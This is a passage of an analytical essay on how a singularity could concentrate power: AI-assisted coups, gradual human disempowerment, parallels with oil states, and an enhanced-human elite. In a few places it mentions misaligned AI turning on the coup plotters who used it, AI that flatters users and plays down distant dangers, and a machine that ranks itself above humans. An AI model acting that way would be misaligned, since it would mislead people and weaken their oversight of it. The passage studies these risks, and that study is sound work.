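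Competition is a better source of hope. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. While that continues, the companies may keep each other in check, as Scott Alexander suggested. Cotra worries that a lead of the same few months could come to mean a much larger lead in ability. Suppose one company is three months ahead when AI begins to speed up research tenfold. In those three months it would make as much progress as previously took two and a half years. The argument depends on a fast intelligence explosion, and Hadshar concedes that the companies behind could catch up if there were none or if it fizzled quickly.

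The markets for AI chips and computing power are very concentrated, but different companies dominate different ones. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A plotter at an AI company might therefore need help from several other companies. A plotter in the White House would have less trouble, because all of these companies except TSMC are American.

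Soldiers and officials might also refuse to take part, which would be a serious obstacle for as long as they did most of the work. Armies also have good reasons not to hand all of that work to machines. Hadshar replies that a conflict between great powers could rush armies into doing so. Her profile cites forecasters who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human control by 2030. She adds that coups can succeed with very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981.

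Such small forces can win because most soldiers want to be on the winning side. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination problems, in which each unit's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Plotters who convince the army that they have already won may face no resistance, and AI could help them create that impression. But Dahomey and Ghana had both had several coups in the preceding years, so they are poor guides to a stable democracy. The plotters also needed the rest of the army to obey them the next morning. These cases show only that a few people can take power when others stand aside. To keep it when others resist, a ruler would need the AI workforce.

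AI could also help people resist a takeover. Steve Feldstein's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls AI a crucial tool of repression but finds that it also helps citizens to organise and expose corruption. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that better surveillance could catch people plotting a coup. Such surveillance can protect an elected government from its generals, but not if the plotter is the head of that government and controls the surveillance.

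Fear of AI might deter a coup. People who suspected that the AI systems were misaligned would hesitate to stage a coup with them, since the systems might turn on them afterwards. This deterrent would weaken as alignment improved.

A successful coup would give the plotters only one country, and Hadshar admits that they could still be far from controlling the world. Davidson and colleagues think the best strategy for a would-be world ruler might be to seize the United States, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there. Other countries would have nuclear weapons and their own AI, so that country's lead in AI would have to be very large. Its people would have lost their say in government long before anyone found out whether the lead was large enough.

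If a small group took control, everyone else might not get it back. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, his allies deserted him, his people rebelled or a foreign power defeated him. An AI government could preserve a ruler's aims after his death, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it would be much easier to guarantee the permanent loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones. If nobody needed people's labour, they would have little to withhold in protest, and a ruler who controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. The population's welfare would then depend on the ruler's generosity.

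## The case that people would lose influence without any seizure of power

Ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup, and without anyone intending it, if companies, governments and households each replaced people with machines because the machines did better work for less money.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so treating them too badly would have hurt the institutions themselves. The second reason is easy to overlook, because no society has ever been able to do without its people.

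If machines filled those roles, people would also be less able to steer society deliberately. Strikes would lose their force, as they would against a ruler with an AI workforce, and so would boycotts once human customers held only a small share of the money.

### How machines could replace each role

People can buy a cup of coffee today because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because customers earn money from their own useful work. If AI took over both existing jobs and any new ones, wages would no longer be households' main source of income.

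Companies would find it difficult to avoid handing work and decisions to AI. One that made a person approve every decision would be slower than its rivals. A program can also be copied in far less time than the years it takes to train a skilled worker. Employers must meet minimum wage, payroll tax and safety requirements for people, but few such requirements for AI. Students and firms that expect machines to take over a job stop investing in the skills for it, so fewer people can do the job, which strengthens the case for automating it.

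A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens, as Hadshar argues, and would need fewer of them as soldiers and officials. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge without an AI of their own. Elections would continue and ministers would still sign the laws, but the ministers might depend on AI to tell them what to pass and what the existing law meant.

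Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. This put some limit on the harm, though it never protected people very well. The limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems could produce and spread by themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could run without people.

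### Why one loss could lead to another

People who lost influence in one area might try to regain it through another. Suppose workers lose their wages, and the government taxes AI companies to give them an income. The workers are no longer poor, but they now depend on the government instead of funding it. If the government also controls AI content to protect people from manipulation, officials gain more power over what voters believe. AI companies can also spend their profits on influencing politicians and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades.

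Links between institutions can also help people. Voters have often used the state to restrain companies, and a free press has often exposed bad governments. The argument therefore depends on the losses spreading faster than the remedies. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because the pressure to automate would affect every institution at about the same time, so people could not rely on any one of them to repair the others. A country that resisted automation might keep its people influential but fall behind countries that automated.

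People could start to lose influence while they still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI in practice, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent machines. Such a team might outperform people working alone even if its output reflected human values less well. More and more important work would then diverge from what people care about, and employment figures would not show it.

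### Rich without influence, or poor as well

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI operations outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers stop making things that only humans need. Entertainment might be almost free while food is unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

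Relative disempowerment would violate only the third condition of safety, that people have a say over the future. Absolute disempowerment would also violate the second and perhaps the first, but it is less plausible, because somebody has to own the money used to outbid people for food. Either humans own it, and the result is extreme inequality rather than a loss for everyone, or AI systems own it, which governments must have allowed. Widespread hunger would also be obvious to voters, and if elections still decided who held power, a politician could easily campaign on ending it.

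Even a large transfer of decisions to machines need not be permanent. People who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule them, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). They lose their influence permanently only when none of these gives them a realistic way to regain it.

### The comparison with oil

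Every society so far has needed its people's labour, but some governments have needed almost no tax revenue from them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. A government that depends on taxes from ordinary work has a selfish reason to build schools and honest courts, whereas one funded by oil mainly needs to extract and export the oil. Political scientists call such an oil-funded country a rentier state, and call the poor record of many of these countries the resource curse.

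Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil production still needs some workers, and oil will run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. AI would keep improving and could replace the workers too. People often reply that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because customers will always want a human to do them. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but governments would no longer have an economic reason to pay for schools.

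Oil states differ in how much their citizens benefit, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a person each year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway used its oil to build a fund worth more than $300,000 for each citizen.

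### What oil has done to democracy

The first large statistical test supported the idea of a curse. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. This fits the argument about AI rather well, because farming needs many workers and its income goes mostly to private sellers, while oil and mining need few workers and their income goes to the state.

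Ross tested three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, so people make fewer demands. They can also afford more police and soldiers. Finally, growth from oil doesn't bring the social changes, such as wider education, that usually help democracy. An AI-funded government could use the first two methods. The third explanation applies less to countries whose people are already well educated when AI arrives.

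Countries with oil might be less democratic for some other reason, though. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule this out by following countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they classed 45 as helped or unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, analysed the same data and found that the long period had hidden the effect. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, so data from most of the two centuries could not show oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below that level moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, those below it did so at more than twice the rate of those above. With the line at $500, the difference was fivefold.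 They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had drawn their conclusion about the 53 countries without comparing them with others. Most of the 53 had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from a wave of nationalisation in the 1970s. Until then a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil, and afterwards governments collected them directly. If they are right, the danger depends on who receives the money. That is a problem for optimists, who usually want governments to tax AI companies heavily and share out the proceeds. The plan would relieve poverty but also put governments in much the same position as the oil states after nationalisation.

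Evidence from falling oil production supports the same conclusion. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* studies 36 countries whose production peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years, and finds that the decline led to more democratic government. The timing of a peak depends partly on geology and is hard to foresee, so politics is less likely to explain both the decline and the reforms. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* suggests that foreign aid could affect governments in a similar way to oil income, which makes the comparison with AI income more plausible.

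The effect has limits. Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* finds that where an oil industry is already established, even a large rise in income changes the political system only slightly. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that it destroys democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite research in which countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil escaped the damage.

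Judging by the history of oil-rich countries, people in dictatorships therefore have more to fear from AI income than people in established democracies. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still staff the government, the army and most of the economy. There is no example of a democracy surviving when the state needs almost nothing from its citizens.

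### Why elites gave people the vote

Governments have reason to look after people they fear as well as people they need. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite on Oman, argue that oil-rich autocrats built welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a similar explanation for democracy in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe let more people vote because they feared revolution. Handing out money would have been simpler, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the unrest ended. The vote let the poor set taxes even after the threat had passed. In their model, elites share the vote when the threat of revolution is serious but comes and goes. They have less need to share it when the threat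 is constant, because they must keep paying the poor anyway.

One theory holds that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. If AI could watch everyone and put down any uprising, that threat would be gone for good, and the theory implies that rulers with such AI would never have extended the vote. But people in democracies already have the vote, and a theory of why elites granted it doesn't settle whether they could quietly take it back. The theory also explains votes for women less well, since few governments expected women to start a revolution.

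The history of monarchy suggests how a formal right can lose its force. Kulveit, replying to a critic online, observed that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how they are spent. Another reader answered that Parliament's supporters had beheaded Charles I and overthrown James II, and that later kings gave up their remaining power peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who refused. Both points seem right. Formal power can last for centuries after real power is gone, but those who are losing real power tend to notice and fight.

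### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, mainly for giving too little weight to resistance. One is by Kulveit and colleagues. In the other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Jedlička argues that in both scenarios every feedback makes things worse and people mostly look on. He thinks real societies would produce opposing feedback.

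People who expect AI to make them powerless might organise early enough to prevent it, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, possibly before the technology arrives. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. He thinks skilled professionals may organise better than earlier workers did, and that Europe, China and the United States are too different to end up with the same future.

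This is a convincing objection to the claim that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that the decline might be gradual for a long time before any revolt. English workers did eventually gain votes and better pay, but factories still needed them then. He is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who think people can still intervene and suggest ways to do it.

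Resistance is most likely to work early, while strikes and votes still have force. The first grievance would probably be lost jobs, which governments could settle with money. Protesters might then accept a good income without gaining any lasting power over the people paying it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of democratization, the poor have reason to refuse such a bargain.

### Whether honest machines would warn people

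The other main objection is that people would have very good advice. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Some people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. Those who run the leading countries and companies would want to keep control, and if alignment worked they could ask a truthful superintelligence whether they were about to lose it. They would also be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

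Davidson's argument is much more reassuring for the owners than for anyone else. An ordinary person would have no say whether or not the owners kept control, though a human elite might at least be generous.

His argument about advice does apply to everyone. People could each have an AI that explained their interests and represented them in politics. Handing decisions to aligned AI might even improve them, since people are often selfish and badly informed. Because the process would be gradual, people could also study problems as they appeared and use AI to help solve them.

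Kulveit replied that much depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AI serves the institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends, but if it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. He also doubts that people's wishes would stay independent of the machines, because culture shapes what people want and AI would produce much of the culture.

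Davidson himself described how the warnings could fail. In his scenario, companies compete to please customers, many of whom prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. A few people insist on honest systems, but everyone else hears their warnings as personal attacks. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where users can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to questions they can't check. Staff at AI companies would also want truthful systems for their own use.

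Good advice would be most valuable early, while people could still act on it. Later, an honest adviser could tell people that the government no longer needs their work, taxes or consent, but knowing this would not give them more power.

### What would show that it was happening

Both sides expect machines to do more of the work, so growth in AI's share of the economy is little evidence for either view. They disagree about whether governments and companies would keep responding to people they no longer needed.

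A change in where governments get their revenue would be an early warning sign. OECD countries, which are mostly rich, got an average of 11.5% of their government revenue from taxes on companies in 2022. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil. A democracy that relied on AI companies nearly that much would have the incentives that Drago and Laine fear, though it might not act on them.

A better test would compare countries that automated quickly with similar countries that automated slowly, since looking only at the first group would repeat the mistake that Andersen and Ross found in the oil research. The argument would gain support if school spending, civil liberties and new laws followed public opinion less closely in the countries that automated quickly. Finding no such difference, even where AI companies paid for most of the government, would count heavily against the argument.

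Kulveit and colleagues propose several other measurements, including how many major business decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much popular culture still comes from people, and how complicated laws become. These would show how much people had delegated. To find out whether people could reverse that delegation, researchers would have to look for cases in which the public wanted a task returned to people. A few successful reversals that cost AI companies a lot of money would be reassuring. Repeated failures despite large majorities in favor would be strong evidence that voters had already lost much of their influence, even if nobody had taken it from them.

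## The case that enhanced humans would leave the rest behind

People who feared losing their place to machines could try to keep up by enhancing their own abilities. Vinge feared that this would create a sinister elite. He argued that humans tend to treat competition as deadly because, for millions of years, their ancestors could die if they lost a contest. Enhancement would give far more intelligence to people who still had this tendency.

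Vinge thought much of the deadliness of competition was unnecessary in the modern world, where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their businesses. But people can only copy what they understand, and an unenhanced person might be unable to follow an enhanced rival's plan even after hearing it explained.

He also suggested that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than one "based on fang and talon". A machine would lack the rivalry that evolution gave humans, but it might also lack the affection, so his suggestion is a better reason to distrust enhanced people than to trust machines.

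Vinge's best hope was that enhanced people would remember their roots and be kind. But he thought a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the person it had once been. *Weak transhumanism* describes a similar worry from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant. People who have lost interest in their own unenhanced past are unlikely to feel much loyalty to strangers who are still unenhanced.

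### How unenhanced people could lose their place

Enhanced people could push others aside without meaning them any harm. Employers would hire them because they did better work, and voters might elect them for the same reason. Eventually, few unenhanced people would hold jobs that involved making decisions for others. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, a short attack on the movement that wants to free humans from their biological limits, asked whether everyone else would have to follow once some people had moved ahead. Parents already face a mild version of this pressure. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses embryo-screening companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

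Genetic advantages could also last longer than money, which heirs can squander and governments can tax. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that a few families are already paying for a possible genetic edge that is unavailable to others. Such an edge would fade if enhanced people had children with unenhanced partners, because each child inherits only half of a parent's DNA. To keep its lead, a family would have to enhance every new generation or find partners from other enhanced families.

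Enhanced humans might become a separate community with its own schools and cities and little reason to care what happened elsewhere. In *When Paths Diverge*, Xenopoulos imagines an elite that uses up the Earth's resources to transcend its own limits and then leaves everyone else on a dying planet. He grew up in South Africa under apartheid, and he remembers that millions of reasonable people went along with it. Apartheid is a useful comparison because it shows that people can build a caste system without any real difference in ability if the law supports it. But white South Africans depended on black workers, whose strikes helped to end the system, while an enhanced elite with machines to do its work would not need other people's labor.

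Enhanced people might also claim to matter more than others. A rich man who bribes his way to the front of a hospital queue breaks a rule that treats patients as equals, but if enhanced people had a higher moral status, the rule itself would put them first.

### Whether equal rights would survive

Fukuyama thought equality might be the first thing lost to enhancement. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, he did not include women or black people. Rich societies came to accept, slowly and after bitter fights, that simply being human entitles someone to equal rights. Fukuyama argued that this idea of equal rights rests on a belief in a shared human essence that matters far more than differences in looks or intelligence. Enhancement would change that essence, and he asked what rights enhanced people would then claim over those they had left behind.

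In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes, arguing that such changes could produce a new species. Its members would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and attack first. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike even if it preferred peace.

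The best-known reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), which argues that societies are always at risk of one group deciding to enslave or kill another, and that they have laws and police to prevent it. These institutions already protect people of very unequal abilities from each other. Bostrom also doubts that humanity would split into two species. Different people would choose different enhancements, so abilities would vary along a continuum and overlap with those of unenhanced people. He points out that the tallest 90% of the population don't gang up on the shortest 10% today, although they could.

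The continuum is a good answer to the idea of a war between two species, at least while enhancements are modest. But the comparison with height understates the risk. Tall people cannot outwit the police or design better weapons than the army, so the law doesn't depend on their consent. Bostrom makes an exception for a being so enhanced that it could take over the planet alone or with a few others. He says whoever created it would have to make sure it had humane inclinations. He was writing in 2005 about a remote possibility, but in a singularity this exception is the case that matters, and his answer to it is a safeguard based on the being's motives.

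Bostrom also rejects the idea that equal respect is a fixed quantity and that giving more to enhanced people would leave less for others. He points out that Western societies have extended full moral recognition to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it away from anyone else. But in each case, people with power extended recognition to people with less. Unenhanced people would need to keep their recognition after power had passed to enhanced people.

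### Whether some beings could count for more

So far, the dispute has been over whether unenhanced people would get equal treatment, on the assumption that they would deserve it. Philosophers also disagree about whether they would deserve it. A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right compared with other beings. Most people think a dog has some moral status, a rock has none, and a human has more than either.

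Allen Buchanan defends equal moral status in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On the view he favours, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account for theirs. Personhood is a threshold, so anyone who has these capacities has the same moral status, however well they use them. A brilliant judge has no more moral status than a muddled one, and a vastly enhanced human would have no more than any other person. *Transhumanism and Moral Equality* argues that unenhanced people would keep their status, because anyone with enough capacity to count as a person now will still have enough when others have more.

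Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks Buchanan has missed the possibility that the threshold for moral status is weak. No improvement beyond a strong threshold makes any difference, while a large improvement beyond a weak one does. Language schools use weak thresholds. Small differences in Spanish don't change which class a student joins, but a large enough difference moves the student from intermediate to advanced. All humans might be in the same moral class because the differences between them are small compared with what enhancement could produce. The equality people observe today therefore fits both kinds of threshold. Agar calls the beings in the next class post-persons.

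Buchanan's defenders have two further objections. The first is that persons are already inviolable, meaning that it is wrong to sacrifice them for others, and nothing can be more inviolable than that. Agar replies, using an argument from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, that inviolability has degrees, since most people would accept the deaths of a few nuclear workers if that were the only way to save a town from a reactor. A post-person could therefore have more of it. The second objection is that nobody can say what the higher status would consist of. Agar replies that we should expect this. If the status depended on a kind of reasoning that humans can't do, then humans couldn't describe it properly, any more than a sheep could describe what makes someone a person.

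Agar argues that post-persons are likely as well as conceivable. He reasons that there are already three levels of moral status (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and no upper limit on how good practical reasoning could become, so it would be surprising if there were no fourth level. He compares this with the search for extraterrestrial life, in which scientists reason from only one inhabited planet.

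His argument is weaker than it looks, because each step between his levels adds a new kind of capacity rather than more of an existing one. Animals differ from rocks in being able to feel, and persons differ from other animals in being able to give and demand reasons. More intelligence might add another new capacity, but three levels that arose in different ways are weak evidence that it would.

Agar argues that ordinary people would lose out even if post-persons, who would have a higher moral status than humans, treated everyone exactly as morality required. Humans run painful and sometimes lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and they give monkeys the resulting drugs only after every human patient has had them. If higher status permits this, post-persons could use humans in the same way, and humans would make excellent test subjects because post-persons would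 be descended from them. The victims could complain about the earlier decision to create post-persons, but not about how post-persons treated them. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that people should avoid any enhancement that risks creating them.

The conclusion depends on humans being right to treat monkeys as they do. Someone who thinks the experiments are wrong can accept that post-persons would have a higher status but deny that this status would entitle them to experiment on anyone. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, takes the more moderate view that possible harm gives critics a better argument than their usual ones but doesn't obviously outweigh the benefits.

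If powerful beings agreed with Agar that they were superior, their belief would be just as dangerous to ordinary people whether it was true or false. Agar recommends deferring to enhanced beings on this question, provided that they are sincere, because they would understand it better. But those who stand to gain from a judgment can be sincere and still wrong, as slave owners often were.

Buchanan's threshold also protects unenhanced people less than it seems to. Most people think that a child of eight matters as much as an adult, yet no country lets her vote, and her parents can overrule her for her own good. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* warns that radically enhanced people might likewise treat others paternalistically or exclude them from cooperation in civil society. Unenhanced people could keep their full moral status and live well under the care of those who knew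 better, but have no say over their future.

### Making people kinder as well as cleverer

If the trouble is that enhanced people would keep their ancestors' instincts, one remedy would be to change those instincts too. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that improving intellect without improving morals is dangerous. They argue that great harm is easier to do than great good, and that as knowledge grows, fewer people are needed to cause such harm. Even if only a tiny fraction of a cleverer population wanted to cause a catastrophe, just one of them would have to succeed. They therefore want research into how to strengthen moral dispositions such as empathy and cooperativeness, perhaps with drugs or genetic changes.

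The bioethicist John Harris objects that moral enhancement could destroy the morality it is meant to improve. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he asks whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it took away a person's chance to choose to be good. He also distinguishes making people act better from making them want to. An enhanced ruler might have good intentions and still do terrible things because he misjudged the consequences.

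The objection about freedom is strongest against a device that blocked all bad choices and weaker against a modest increase in kindness, because some people are already kinder than others and nobody thinks the kinder people are less free. In *Normal Human Variation* (2013), Kahane and Savulescu criticise Harris's arguments and suggest that enhancement could change human life radically without taking anyone outside the normal range. Bringing the least compassionate people up to the average would be an example.

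Moral enhancement, however, has a practical flaw as protection for unenhanced people. If it were voluntary, those who most wanted to dominate others would have the most reason to refuse it. Making it compulsory would require a government strong enough to impose it on the enhanced, and such a government could simply enforce equal rights. More empathy might not help either, since people tend to feel it most for those who resemble them, and an enhanced class could become very kind to its own members without treating others any better. Moral enhancement would be most useful before a gap opens, while everyone is still about equally powerful and can agree to the same treatment.

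### What enhancement can do so far

None of this is close to happening through biology. The most advanced commercial product is embryo selection. A couple produces several embryos by IVF. A company then reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict traits such as height, disease risk and intelligence. The couple then chooses which embryo to implant.

The American start-up Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, choosing the best embryo instead of one at random would add only about half as many points.

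The expected IQ gain from choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score out of ten is roughly 15 × 1.54 × √(*R*²/2). The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and the best of ten embryos usually lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average. *R*² is the share of the differences in intelligence between people that the score can predict, and the formula halves it because siblings are more alike than strangers. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports an *R*² of 12% for general intelligence at age 25, and 15% after combining measurements from different ages, which gives a gain of 5.7 to 6.3 points. A critical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulates 100,000 families and also gets about 6, as an upper bound. In 2016–17, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the limit at 9 points, assuming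 that scores would one day predict a third of the differences.

Six points would move an average child to about the 66th percentile. That might be worth having, but it is well within the normal range of differences between siblings. The gain would often be smaller, because most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight. Even if a family gained six points in every generation and always found partners from families that had done the same, gaining 30 points would take five generations, or more than a century.

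The predictions may not be reliable enough to sell. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of this kind of screening. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, adds that it best suits couples who can produce ten or more viable embryos, which many people who need IVF cannot do. The scores also come mostly from studies of Europeans and predict less well for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry. If the technology did become powerful, it would at first favour people already among the world's richest.

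Brain implants are even further from creating an elite. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, found 80 people worldwide who had received implants to restore movement or communication. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites a count of 214 patients, using a broader definition. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people, and in November 2026 it announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can lead to approval for sale (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The device's threads pick up the brain activity that goes with an intended movement, and software turns it into commands for a computer.

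A paralysed person can use the implant to move a cursor or type. This is a great benefit to someone who could do neither, but a healthy person can already do both by hand. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk hopes humans and machines will eventually merge, but the present device doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

Ordinary AI has done more to raise what people can achieve. Vinge expected something like this in 1993, when he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He counted such teams as intelligence amplification. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) with 453 professionals, those with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number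 of problems they solved per hour by 15%. Both studies tested systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so the advantage today is probably larger for many tasks.

In both studies, the weaker workers gained the most. AI therefore widened the gap between users and non-users but narrowed the gap among users, and that narrowing is the opposite of what a malicious elite would need. This may change when AI does whole projects, because the benefit will then go to whoever can afford to run the most copies.

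### Whether enhancements would spread

Kurzweil expects enhancements to become as cheap as mobile phones did. If they do, an elite could not keep them to itself. AI assistants have spread this way so far.

Treatments that need a surgeon or a fertility clinic spread more slowly. Deep brain stimulation, an implant that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, won American approval in 1997. Jha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, report that it has since helped more than 244,000 people worldwide, but that only 1% to 2% of eligible American patients with Parkinson's or essential tremor receive it each year. They attribute this to obstacles such as fear of surgery rather than doubt that it works. A healthy person would have even more reason to hesitate before brain surgery. Embryo selection, meanwhile, can't enhance anyone who is already alive.

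Poor countries would probably wait longest for enhancement. Fukuyama expected it to be out of reach for most of their citizens, and *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement* says the philosophical debate has given them far too little attention. Rules on access could help, but without such rules, how quickly enhancement spread would depend on what people could pay.

Delay matters more for enhancement than for phones. Someone who bought a phone ten years late got a better one and lost little. Someone who became more intelligent ten years late might find that earlier buyers had already developed the next enhancement, bought up the land and written the rules. If the gains from enhancement levelled off, as they do with education, latecomers would catch up as the technology spread. But if each enhancement made the next one easier to get, the early buyers could remain in charge permanently, even if the technology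 eventually reached everyone.

Wide access would also not help people who refused enhancement. Some would have religious objections, and others might prefer to stay as they are. The more their neighbours enhanced themselves, the greater their disadvantage would become.

### Whether machines would get there first

A child selected as an embryo at the end of 2026 will turn 18 in about 2045, the year Kurzweil expects the singularity. She may have an extra six IQ points. By then, AI companies will have had almost two decades to improve systems they now replace several times a year. If machine intelligence far surpasses humans in that time, it will surpass her too, and her advantage over her unenhanced classmates will hardly matter by comparison.

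An enhanced class therefore seems unlikely to bring about the singularity, or to dominate other people, before machines could. The main exception would be if governments halted AI at about its present level for most of a century. Human enhancement would then have time to catch up, perhaps through gene editing that went well beyond choosing among natural embryos. People who want such a halt for safety would also have to worry about Vinge's elite.

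Radical enhancement could also arrive after superhuman AI, because AI might solve the problems in brain surgery and genetics that now hold it back. A superintelligence might learn to enhance adults, so there would be no need to wait for a new generation to grow up. But whoever controlled the AI would decide who became enhanced. The division between the enhanced and the rest would result from an existing concentration of power, and could make that concentration harder to undo by giving the people in power better minds.

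Agar's argument would also apply to the machines, because nothing in it limits moral status based on cognitive capacity to humans. A machine might come to believe that it had higher moral status than humans, and it would then rank enhanced people below itself along with everyone else.

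## Whether those in control would be generous

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came away worried from a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, who had given him part of a forthcoming book. The book quoted another writer, who argued that if machines did all the work and people kept control of them, that control would belong to a tiny elite. Elites already run large systems, the writer argued, but this one would have better techniques for managing everyone else and would no longer need their labour.

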